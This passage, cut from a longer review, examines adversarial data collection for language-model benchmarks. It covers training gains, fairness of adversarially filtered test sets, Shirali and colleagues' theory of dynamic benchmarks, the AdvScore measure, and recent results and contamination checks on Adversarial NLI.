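Neither experiment found a clear benefit on material from other sources. Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on HANS, a dataset built to detect models that rely on word overlap, and on a part of MultiNLI drawn from unfamiliar kinds of text. All three models did about as well as the copy of RoBERTa trained on none of the new hypotheses. The improvement appeared only on new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs used in training, and each model had been trained on about 700 examples per paragraph. Kaushik and colleagues trained their models on about three questions per passage, and most of their tests used other passages and other styles of question. Their task also differed, since the model had to find an answer in the text instead of choosing between two labels.

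Wallace and colleagues suggested that Kaushik and colleagues had found no general benefit because they ran only one round. Their own results partly support this, since ordinary data was better in the early rounds. But data written against the static model, which did not change between rounds, still beat ordinary data by round 20. Kaushik and colleagues also did not simply collect too little data, since each of their BERT training sets was larger than everything that survived the checks in 20 rounds of dynamic collection.

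Two other differences could have helped Wallace and colleagues. They checked every hypothesis, which kept out many faulty items, and they started from a model already trained on several large ordinary datasets. That starting point resembles the mixed training in the other experiment, where the disadvantage of adversarial data nearly vanished when the questions were a random sample. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Together, the results favour adversarial writing when a model will answer new questions about the same material, but they give no reason to expect broader robustness from it.

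### Does the test measure the task or one model?

Supporters of adversarial collection want it to produce harder tests as well as training data. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to using it for tests, arguing that a test made from one model's errors can reward other models for being different from that model, even if they are no better.

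Suppose that models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, and that their errors are unrelated. On a test built from the 100 questions that A missed, A would score zero. B would get about 90 right, because most of its errors are on questions that A answered correctly, which the test leaves out. B would appear to be about 90 points ahead even though the two are equally accurate, and if the researchers had used B to build the test, A would appear to be ahead by the same amount. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the training data that the original model used, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

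They also object that keeping only the questions the model in the loop gets wrong removes whatever that model already does well. If it handles negation, the test may contain little negation, and a later model that fails at negation will lose almost no points. This kind of gap appeared in the questions that fooled BERT, few of which were "when" questions. Bowman and Dahl argue that a valid test of reading has to cover all the skills that reading requires, including those that current models have mastered.

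Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary test sets with better questions and more careful labels, but the sets would have to be very large. They estimate that reliably detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect 500,000 questions with ten labels each to cost more than $1 million. They would also accept occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to write valid questions against each of several systems. Each system would face questions written against it, so no single model's errors would determine the test.

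In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how adversarial test sets affect model rankings. They relied mainly on adversarial filtering of existing questions because paying people to write new ones against many models would have been expensive. They used a partly trained model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the training data in this form. They discarded any test question that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few questions were left to remove. They did this with 18 models on four datasets and scored fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

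Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for every model. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The rankings also changed from one filtered set to another. Better models still tended to rank higher on two datasets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, where scores remained well above chance, but the order became much less reliable on SNLI and MultiNLI. Some of the change in order is probably noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places.

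The model used for filtering was penalized more consistently. When Phang and colleagues scored each model on sets filtered with its own underlying network, nearly all of the models fell several places in the ranking and none rose. This supports part of Bowman and Dahl's objection, that the test is unfair to the model used to build it, but it does not show that an unusual but mediocre model would rank first.

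Filtering also favoured disputed questions. Individual workers agreed with the accepted label 88.5% of the time on the full MultiNLI set, but 73.2% of the time on the questions that survived filtering with the strongest model. Disputed questions may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a plain accuracy score counts them all the same way.

Phang and colleagues had less evidence on questions people write to fool a model. They tested the same models, trained only on ordinary data, on Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*. In rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models performed at chance, while the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer network, did better. RoBERTa, the model the writers had tried to fool, again fell below chance. In *Beat the AI*, stronger models still did relatively well. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from so few datasets, but they advise against judging a test's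 difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

Kiela and colleagues had raised a version of this objection when they presented Dynabench, without naming Bowman and Dahl. Their main answer was to use several models in the loop, and they had begun a fourth round of Adversarial NLI with two different types of model. This should weaken the penalty for any one model, though Phang and colleagues note that combining models when filtering would not solve the problem of disputed labels. Kiela and colleagues also planned to keep scoring models on earlier rounds and on good static tests, which would help to cover gaps.

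Kiela and colleagues also disagree with Bowman and Dahl about what a test is for. They consider average performance less interesting than the worst case, because people may rely on these systems in critical settings. A test that concentrates on errors is useful for studying the worst case even if it doesn't represent ordinary language. It doesn't show how often the errors would occur in ordinary use, and they accept that evaluation should include natural questions too. Their most optimistic claim is that if collection continues, writers will eventually expose and correct any bias in the models. But Wallace and colleagues' 20 rounds ended almost nine points short of human accuracy, and there is a mathematical proof that progress can stall.

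All of these experiments used networks of roughly BERT's generation. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats any of them with large language models. The nearest match, *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), had a language model, instead of people, alter inference pairs so that the correct label changed. After training, the error rate on entailments altered into neutral pairs fell from 19.6% to 9.0% on the original set of altered pairs, but only from 15.4% to 12.4% on a new set. On entailments altered into contradictions, the error rate more than halved on both sets.

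## A mathematical account of why repeated rounds can stop paying

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), proves that when people repeatedly collect a model's errors and retrain it on them, progress can stall before the errors run out. The proof applies to the procedure behind Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, and it holds even if the writers can find every kind of error the model makes.

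### Questions, error sets and rounds

Imagine the full stock of questions that matter, each with a weight for how often it comes up. Every question has one right answer out of two, and the complete list of right answers is the true labelling, $f$. A model $h$ gives its own answer to each question $x$. Its error set $E_h$ contains the questions on which it differs from the true labelling, and its error rate is the total weight of that set:

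$$R(h) = \Pr\big(h(x) \neq f(x)\big) = \Pr(E_h).$$

Each round has three steps.

1. Developers train a model on the current data. They can always get its error rate on that data down to some level $\epsilon$, but not necessarily any lower.
2. Writers collect a pile of questions from the model's error set, in proportion to their weights.
3. The organisers mix this pile with the starting data and all the earlier piles, in equal shares. The mixture is the training data for the next round.

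After the last round, the final answer to each question is the majority vote of all the models. The aim is an error rate well below $\epsilon$ for this vote. Shirali and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy can still perform poorly in practice if real-world cases are concentrated in the 5% it gets wrong.

### What three rounds guarantee

If training were perfect, so that $\epsilon$ was zero, three rounds would be enough. No model would repeat an error from an earlier pile, so no two models would miss the same question. In a vote of three, at least two would always be right.

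With imperfect training, the models can share some errors, but the proof limits how many. Suppose the starting data matches the full stock of questions, and the first model misses at most a share $\epsilon$ of them. The second model trains on an equal mixture of starting data and the first model's errors. If its error rate on the whole mixture is at most $\epsilon$, its error rate on either half is at most $2\epsilon$. It therefore repeats at most a share $2\epsilon$ of the first model's errors, so the errors the two models share make up at most $2\epsilon \times \epsilon = 2\epsilon^2$ of all questions.

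The third model trains on three equal parts, so its error rate on each part is at most $3\epsilon$. It shares at most $3\epsilon \times \epsilon = 3\epsilon^2$ with the first model and $3\epsilon \times 2\epsilon = 6\epsilon^2$ with the second. The vote goes wrong only when at least two models miss the same question, so

$$R(\text{vote}) \le 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2.$$

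For a starting error of 10%, this gives 11%, which is no improvement. The often-quoted order of magnitude, $\epsilon^2$, would give 1%, but it leaves out the constant of 11. That constant is higher than it needs to be, because the second model's error rates on the two halves add up to at most $2\epsilon$, so they cannot both equal $2\epsilon$. With this taken into account, the same constraints give at most $6\epsilon^2$, or 6%. The guarantee is much stronger when the models are already accurate. Even with the constant of 11, a starting error of 1% falls to 0.11%.

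The bound also weakens quickly if the starting data differs from the full stock of questions. It then has an extra term, $8\epsilon d$, where $d$ is the largest difference, for any pair of models, between how often they disagree on the starting data and how often they disagree on the full stock. With a starting error of 5% and a $d$ of 10%, the bound rises from 2.75% to 6.75%. This is higher than the starting error, so the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

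### How an error can survive every round

Shirali and colleagues then prove that no number of further rounds can guarantee an error rate below $\epsilon^2/8$, however the organisers weight the piles or the votes. For a starting error of 10%, this floor is 0.125%, or one question in 800.

The proof constructs a case in which this happens, with 800 equally common questions and 20 models that each miss 20 of them. All the models miss one question in common, and each model's other 19 errors are unique to it. Every model then has an error rate of 2.5% on the starting data and 5% on each earlier pile, because it repeats one of the 20 errors in that pile. Both rates are below 10%, so the developers have met all the procedure's requirements, but every model still misses the shared question.

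From the 21st round on, the developers can produce an old model again. It gets its own pile completely wrong, but that pile is now only one of 21 equal parts of the data. Its average error rate is

$$\frac{2.5\% + 100\% + 19 \times 5\%}{21} \approx 9.4\%,$$

which is still under 10%. The same models can therefore come back forever. Their vote gets 799 questions right, because at most a few models miss any of them, and always gets the last one wrong. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model to lose earlier abilities as it trains on new material. As the piles accumulate, each has less influence on the average, so a model can fail one of them entirely and still meet the target.

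Progress can stall after three rounds in the sense that three rounds guarantee an error rate on the order of $\epsilon^2$, and no number of rounds guarantees a smaller order. But at a starting error of 10%, the published guarantee is 11% and the floor is 0.125%, so a fourth or tenth round could still help a lot. The proof also shows only that a bad sequence of models can occur, not that it is common. The construction requires models flexible enough to answer the 800 questions in any pattern, though a companion theorem gives a similar floor for much simpler models.

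### Disagreement among annotators

So far every question has had a right answer that the writers know. To represent disagreement, Shirali and colleagues assign random answers to a share $\delta$ of the questions. Any model will be wrong on about half of these, so they keep appearing among its errors.

Suppose that 20 questions in every 100 have random answers, and that $\epsilon$, now the gap between the model's error rate and the best achievable one, is 10%. The model misses about 10 of the random questions and at most 10 of the other 80. At least half of the pile therefore consists of questions with no reliable answer. After the organisers mix the pile with the starting data, these questions make up at least 35% of the next round's data, compared with 20% at the start. In general,

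$$\text{share of random answers in the first pile} \ge \frac{1}{1 + 2\epsilon/\delta}.$$

A better model makes this worse. If $\epsilon$ is 1% instead of 10%, the model still misses 10 questions with random answers but at most one of the others, so random answers make up at least 91% of the pile and 55% of the next round's data. When $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, random answers remain a substantial share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\epsilon$. Models trained on such data can do unexpectedly badly on the questions with clear answers.

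In real collections, other people check the items and the organisers discard many of the disputed ones. This calculation omits that step, which lowers $\delta$ but doesn't bring it to zero. Phang and colleagues' filtering experiment also fits the result, because the questions left after filtering with a strong model were the ones on which annotators agreed least.

Noisy labels do less harm when nobody selects questions by whether a model missed them. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that a benchmark can rank models reliably even with unreliable annotators, and that collecting just one label per item is best. That result is about comparing models, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that training on a growing set of errors can go wrong. But it offers little reassurance about a test made from one model's apparent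 errors, because the bad labels are no longer spread evenly.

### A design that does better, at a price

Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design, which treats the vote of three models as a single model. The organisers run three ordinary rounds and take a vote. Writers then collect the errors of that vote, and the organisers add them to the starting data for a second block of three rounds. For the third block, they add the errors of both earlier votes. The final answer is a vote among the three blocks, so it depends on nine models.

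This lowers the guaranteed error from the order of $\epsilon^2$ to the order of $\epsilon^3$. Shirali and colleagues prove that the extra layer doesn't square the error again to give $\epsilon^4$, a possibility they had considered. The table applies their published constants to three starting errors, assuming the starting data matches the full stock of questions.

| Starting error | 10% | 5% | 1% |
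|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary rounds, guaranteed maximum ($11\epsilon^2$) | 11% | 2.75% | 0.11% |
| Any number of ordinary rounds, floor ($\epsilon^2/8$) | 0.125% | 0.031% | 0.00125% |
| Hierarchical design, guaranteed maximum ($543\epsilon^3$) | 54% | 6.8% | 0.054% |
| Hierarchical design, floor ($\epsilon^3/2$) | 0.05% | 0.006% | 0.00005% |

Each floor is the error that can remain in the worst case. The hierarchical design guarantees a lower maximum error than three ordinary rounds only when the starting error is below about 2%. Above that, its advantage is a lower floor.

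The design needs nine rounds of annotation, and the organisers can't save time by running the blocks side by side, because separate groups of writers might find the same weaknesses. A third layer would take 27 rounds, more than the longest collection Shirali and colleagues knew of, the 20-round experiment on ten paragraphs. They also considered keeping the corrections in the model by adding a new component after each round, which resembles boosting, a standard way of combining many weak models into a strong one. In theory, this can bring the error to zero. Of the two versions they considered, one learns too slowly when there are many possible questions, and the other requires reweighting every possible question after each round.

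### Simulations with small networks

To see whether bad sequences occur outside the proof, Shirali and colleagues simulated the ordinary procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. They first trained a base model on each dataset and kept only the items it got right, so that a network of the same design could in principle answer all of them. They then trained a new network in each round, giving more weight to items earlier networks had missed instead of having people write new ones. They repeated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starting points.

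On average, the error rate of the vote levelled off above zero on both datasets, with more fluctuation on SNLI. This is consistent with the theory, but imperfect training of small networks could also produce it. The image network had about 40,000 parameters and the language network about 120,000, and the base models reached only 73% and 68% accuracy on their own training data.

A second analysis connects the results to the proof more directly. In the constructed bad case, whenever two models share an error, the vote also gets that question wrong. Shirali and colleagues measured how closely the early rounds of each run resembled this pattern. On CIFAR-10, runs that resembled it more after four rounds tended to have a higher error at round 25, with a correlation of 0.46. On SNLI, the correlation between resemblance at round 6 and the final error was 0.68. The vote's error rate in the same early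 rounds predicted the final error poorly on both datasets. This is hard to reconcile with another of their conclusions, that a run that is going well will continue to do so. They base that conclusion on the steady spread of results across runs, but the spread could stay the same even if the runs changed rank.

### Models that nobody refits on the errors

The theory describes a developer who retrains on data in which the collected errors make up a large, fixed share. Developers now usually pretrain a language model on vast amounts of text, train it further on many other tasks, and later replace it with a new one. The collected questions may be a tiny part of the new model's training data or absent from it. Nothing then limits how many old errors the new model repeats, so the guarantee for three rounds no longer holds. The proof that progress can stall no longer applies either, because the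 new model may improve for reasons unrelated to the collection, such as a larger network or more text. The theory also keeps $\epsilon$ the same in every round, whereas a new generation of models may lower it. The floor therefore does not limit how hard models can become to stump.

Another difference is that the theory uses a majority vote of all the models, while people normally use only the newest one. The theory's guarantee for a single model is much weaker. With $\epsilon$ at 10%, the third model could miss up to 30% of the original questions and still meet its target, provided that it got both sets of errors right. This could happen to any developer who still trains heavily on adversarial questions, and it resembles the losses on ordinary questions that Kaushik and colleagues measured.

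The argument about disagreement still applies almost unchanged, because it depends on how people select the questions, not on how developers train the next model. As models improve, faulty questions therefore still make up a growing share of apparent errors, which is one reason to check the answer keys of expert exams with particular care.

An average can also hide old errors. If a test combines 20 equal rounds, a new model can fail one round completely and still score 95%. This matters for tests that keep growing. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other systems that act in physical or simulated surroundings, predicts that such tests will become more common. It recommends fixed snapshots and rolling banks of test items to keep results comparable as new failures are added. Kiela and colleagues' plan to test every model on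 all previous rounds would reveal forgotten material if each round had its own score. It would not reveal an error like the one in the 800-question example, which takes up only a twentieth of every pile. Finding that error requires checking which individual questions every successive model gets wrong.

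## Measuring whether an old adversarial set is still hard

The questions that every model gets wrong include both hard and faulty ones, and a success rate can't separate them. Sung and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about Georgia. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear, while "What is a capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, because Atlanta and Tbilisi both fit. Both could have a 40% success rate, but the people who get the clear one right should mostly be those who know a lot. Knowledge helps little with the ambiguous one, because people have to guess which Georgia the writer meant.

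Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes use of this difference. From the full record of who answered what correctly, it estimates the skill of every respondent, human or model, together with two properties of every question:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that respondent $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\beta_i$ is the respondent's skill and $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, $\gamma_j$, sets how steeply the probability rises with skill. A respondent whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If $\gamma_j$ is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and someone one unit below has 27%. If $\gamma_j$ is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%. If $\gamma_j$ is close to zero, everyone has about a 50% chance, as Sung and colleagues expect for the ambiguous question.

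### Building AdvScore

AdvScore is the measure that Sung and colleagues built on these curves. It starts from the human-model margin. They take the people whose skill is above the human average and use the mean of those skills, $\beta_H$, to represent skilled people. They do the same for models to get $\beta_M$. The margin is the difference between the two probabilities on the question's curve:

$$\mu_j = p_j(\beta_H) - p_j(\beta_M)$$

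If $\beta_H$ is 1, $\beta_M$ is 0, difficulty is 0.5 and discrimination is 2, skilled people have a 73% chance of answering correctly and skilled models have a 27% chance, so the margin is 0.46.

Dividing the margin by $1 + \delta_j$ then discounts it for disagreement among experts. Experts here are known trivia experts or online participants whose skill is at least one standard deviation above the average. Each expert has a probability of answering the question correctly, and $\delta_j$ is the average distance of these probabilities from their mean.

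The last part is a bonus for questions that separate strong respondents from weak ones. Statisticians measure how much a question reveals about a respondent at a given skill level by $\gamma^2 p(1-p)$, which is largest where the outcome is most uncertain. Sung and colleagues add this up over all skill levels. The slope of the curve is $\gamma p(1-p)$, and the curve rises from 0 to 1, so the total is simply $\gamma$. They convert it to a scale from 0 to 1:

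$$\kappa_j = 1 - e^{-\gamma_j}$$

The combined formula is

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1 + \delta_j}\,(1 + \kappa_j),$$

and the score of a whole set is the average over its questions. A positive score means that skilled people have the advantage.

For the question about the world's largest desalination plant, the margin is -0.192, the disagreement 0.147 and the discrimination 0.98. Dividing -0.192 by 1.147 gives -0.167, and multiplying that by 1.98 gives -0.331.

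The formula doesn't support Sung and colleagues' claim that this score confirms the question is ambiguous. A $\kappa$ of 0.98 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 3.9, a very steep curve, whereas an ambiguous question should have a flat one. The negative score comes entirely from the margin, and the discount moves it closer to zero. If nearly everyone misses a question, these curves can only represent it as very difficult. Some versions of item response theory add a third property, feasibility, to identify such questions, but Sung and colleagues leave that to later work.

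The discount is also weak. It can never remove more than a third of the margin, because $\delta$ cannot exceed 0.5. It depends on how far the experts' estimated chances differ, not on whether they gave different answers, so a flat curve, which gives every expert the same chance, produces no discount. One AdvQA question asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. People got it right 67% of the time and models 8%, yet it scores only 0.188. Sung and colleagues attribute the low score to ambiguity, since the sky has several colours, but the discount lowers the score by only about 10%.

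Another limitation is that the group with the higher representative skill has the better chance on every question in the set, because $\gamma$ is always positive. Difficulty and discrimination change the size of the margin but not its sign. For example, one question asks when the university where plutonium was discovered was founded. People got it right 45% of the time and models 17%, but its AdvScore is -0.365 because the skilled models did better than the skilled people on the set as a whole. Sung and colleagues cite such cases to show that success rates can mislead. The same cases also show that AdvScore is better suited to comparing whole sets than to judging single questions.

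### Four sets from 2020 to 2024

Sung and colleagues scored four sets with ten models. Quizbowl writers made the TrickMe collection in 2018, and FM2 comes from the game *Fool Me Twice*. Bamboogle, from 2022, contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state by area. AdvQA is the researchers' own set of trivia questions. The researchers report 9,347 human responses in total but 10,391 for Bamboogle alone, so at least one figure must be wrong or count something different.

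| | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | -0.07 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | -0.21 | -0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The ranking is less secure because different people answered each set. Teams of trivia experts and online workers answered AdvQA, but only online workers answered Bamboogle. One of these workers replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film, while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. A trivia team would probably have known the answer, so Bamboogle might have scored higher with stronger players.

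Sung and colleagues traced the decline by adding models in order of release, from DPR, a 2020 system that retrieves passages, to the Llama 3 models and Command R+ in 2024. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over four years. Bamboogle's score began to fall in 2021, and Bamboogle and FM2 have both had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell least and was the highest in 2024.

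The early part of this record is thin, with 2020 scores from only one retrieval system. That system also gave feedback to the AdvQA writers, who were trying to fool it. AdvQA dates from 2023, so it had only about a year to become outdated, and its scores for 2020 to 2022 show how older models would have done on newer questions.

A negative score also doesn't mean that models have solved a set. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that looks up evidence before it answers but still missed 29 of Bamboogle's 125 questions, partly because its sources supported a wrong fact or it took too few or too many steps.

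### AdvQA and the questions that stayed hard

Five writers from the trivia community produced 399 questions for AdvQA, of which 182 remained after editing and complaints from players. Their writing interface showed the Wikipedia page for the intended answer, the passages that two search systems retrieved, and the answers of several small models, including DistilBERT and T5. It also highlighted the words that most influenced a model's answer. These models were weak even for spring 2023, when they wrote the questions and GPT-4 had just come out.

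The questions nevertheless kept a positive margin against a group that included GPT-4 and Llama 3. They stayed harder than *Beat the AI* would suggest, since questions written against its weakest model were only moderately hard for its strongest. The expert writers and strict editing may have helped. The contest also paid $500, $250 and $100 to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores, which gave writers a reason to aim for the measure on which AdvQA later came first.

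One question asks for the president of the country that the second letter in BRICS stands for. GPT-4 answered "Russia", which is only the first step of the reasoning. Sung and colleagues labelled each question by topic and by the kind of trick it used, then ran a regression to see which labels went with high scores. Commonsense knowledge and lifestyle topics contributed most. But only 8 questions were labelled commonsense knowledge and 11 lifestyle, compared with 50 for multi-step reasoning and 57 for combining familiar clues, so a few unusual questions could have produced the result.

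The labels are also imprecise. AdvQA's example of a commonsense question about lifestyle asks which play you get if you take four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Answering it requires knowing that both belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of American colleges, subtracting four from seven, and recalling Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*. A limited search found no AdvQA scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so it's unclear whether questions like this still fool current models.

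### Adversarial NLI in 2024 and 2026

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on the third round of Adversarial NLI. None scored above 70%, not even Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. On MultiNLI and some of the other inference sets in the paper, the best models reached 80% to 90%. The models were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and they did poorly until the prompt included at least one worked example.

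Two years later, in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on all three rounds. They also tested the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues released, which was trained on Adversarial NLI. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. The last column covers 148 new items, which two other language models wrote for the study without the best-known accidental clues.

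| | Adversarial NLI, mean of three rounds | MultiNLI | New items without clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 56.1 | 87.8 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 | 96.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 | 98.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 | 97.3 |
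| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 77.9 | 71.8 | 93.9 |

The RoBERTa figure for MultiNLI comes from a smaller version of the network trained only on that task. No large language model beats that figure by more than two points, but on Adversarial NLI the best models score about 20 points higher than RoBERTa. Adversarial NLI therefore shows progress that MultiNLI doesn't, and current models' scores on it still differ widely.

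These scores probably understate what current models can do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis switched reasoning off in every model that allowed it and asked for a one-word answer. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned first, and it got the highest score, though on just the first 400 items of each task. Some models also favour one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of MultiNLI items, even though there are three labels to choose from. For models that report the probability of each label, subtracting each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest can correct this. Only the new-item column includes this correction, where possible. The study also leaves out several of the strongest models of 2026, so it can't show how close the best systems are to the ceiling.

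Some of the apparent progress may be due to which model the writers were trying to fool. With a correction for its label preference, OLMo 3 32B scores 74% on round 1, 61% on round 2 and 57% on round 3, while RoBERTa scores 74%, 49% and 46%. Workers wrote round 1 against BERT and the other two rounds against RoBERTa, and OLMo is ahead only on those two. Bowman and Dahl predicted an effect of this kind. It can't explain all of the progress, since OLMo had no known training on the task, while RoBERTa had trained on all three rounds.

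It's also unclear how high a perfect reader would score. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity about the right label in every case. For one of these "errors", 31 of 100 people had chosen the same label as the model. Nobody has checked the remaining Adversarial NLI errors in either study for this kind of ambiguity. Without human scores on the same items, these results also can't be used to calculate a human-model margin or an AdvScore.

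### Improvement or exposure?

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test, a problem known as contamination. The passages in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI came from Wikipedia, which is in nearly every language model's training data. Training on a passage may help a model a little with its subject, but it doesn't reveal the label or the hypothesis that a worker later wrote about the passage.

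Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo 3 models, for runs of 13 words from each item. They found 72% of the passages from round 1, 71% from round 2 and 34% from round 3, but only 18 of the 719 hypotheses long enough to check. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) similarly reports that earlier studies found overlap between training data and Adversarial NLI but argued that the labels had not leaked. It adds that poor scores don't rule out contamination, because a model can see a difficult item in training and still get it wrong.

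Madaan and colleagues measured the effect on scores directly. They trained two Llama-style models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. They compared accuracy on the full test with accuracy on the items that overlapped least with that data. The two accuracies were almost the same on every inference set. But nearly every Adversarial NLI item shared at least one run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with the training data, so the strictest comparison on that set left too few clean items to be informative.

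Another check is to ask a model to fill in a missing word, which it should do more often for text it has memorised. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first tried this, Qwen3.8-27B recovered 59% to 69% of the hidden words in Adversarial NLI. It had copied most of them from the item's other sentence or passage. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 27% and 34%, compared with 29% for MultiNLI. Without that restriction, the test would have greatly overstated memorisation.

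Their main experiment removed all the nouns from each item. A model that recognises an item from training should still do fairly well on what remains, and so should a model that relies on accidental clues such as "not" or "never". To compare models of different accuracy, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated the share of above-chance performance that survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

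Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, about 33% with three labels. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI. Mistral Large 3's accuracy on Adversarial NLI, for example, fell from 64% to about 40%, not far above guessing. Grok 4.7 was the exception, keeping 38% of its above-chance performance on Adversarial NLI and 43% on MultiNLI.

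Items whose passages appeared in OLMo's training data were no more likely than other items to be answered correctly after words were removed. Of 80 such comparisons across models, datasets and types of alteration, 7 showed a reliable difference, some in each direction. About 4 would be expected by chance. Together with the results for nouns, this makes it unlikely that memorisation is the main explanation for the scores. Memorisation can't be ruled out, because the search would miss paraphrased copies and the training data of most of the models is secret. A developer may also have trained on Adversarial NLI's published training items, which would teach a model the style of the test without revealing any test answers.

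The new items give the clearest evidence that the models can do the task itself. Their premises come from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, and volunteers checked the labels. All eight models got at least 93% right on the items without clues. But these items are much easier than Adversarial NLI. They weren't written to fool a model, each premise is a single sentence, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the items on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. Testing directly whether the gains on Adversarial NLI carry over would require new items written by people to fool a current model, with the same kind of passages and checks.

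### Age, secrecy and saturation

Keeping a test secret would prevent developers from training on it, but may not keep it useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Still, the result fits the idea that developers can learn the general form of a test without seeing its questions.

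They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are those two scores and $\text{SE}$ is the standard error of the difference, then

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right].$$

A value near 1 means the test doesn't separate the top models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with values of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, though the rise with age was not statistically significant on its own.

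The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. If the top models score between 88% and 90% on a test of 10,000 questions, treating it as if it had 100 gives an $S$ of about 0.8, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, $S$ is practically zero, because a two-point gap on a test that large is very unlikely to be chance. Only 18% of the benchmarks in their sample fell into the same one of five saturation categories under both calculations, although the ranking remained similar. Their measure also doesn't require high scores. If five models all got 30%, a test would look saturated even though each model got most of the questions wrong.

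Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age, which is consistent with AdvQA's slower decline. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that adversarial writing and regular updates make a test last longer, citing Dynabench as an example. They base this on the design of such tests, not on a comparison of adversarial and ordinary benchmarks.

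## Quiz matches on questions written to fool the machine

Most test sets present a complete question and require one answer. In quizbowl, players may interrupt as the clues get easier, so a match also tests whether they can judge when they know enough to answer. Since 2015, the computer scientist Jordan Boyd-Graber and his colleagues at the University of Maryland have run such matches between people and computers in a project called QANTA (Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity).

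*Can AI and People Play Nice* (Carroll, 2026) includes a practice question that begins with an economist who needed nearly a year to license a small garment workshop. The question then mentions his phrase "dead capital" and his book *The Other Path*, and ends by asking for the Peruvian economist who shares his name with a conquistador. A specialist might answer "Hernando de Soto" after the first sentence, but most players would need the last.

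A correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong interruption costs 5 and shuts the player's whole team out of the question, so the opponents can listen to the remaining clues without any competition. Suppose that two teams are equally good, so that neither gains on average by waiting, and that the opponents are sure to get the answer if they hear all the clues. A player who interrupts with probability $p$ of being right then changes the score difference by an average of

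$$10p - 15(1 - p) = 25p - 15,$$

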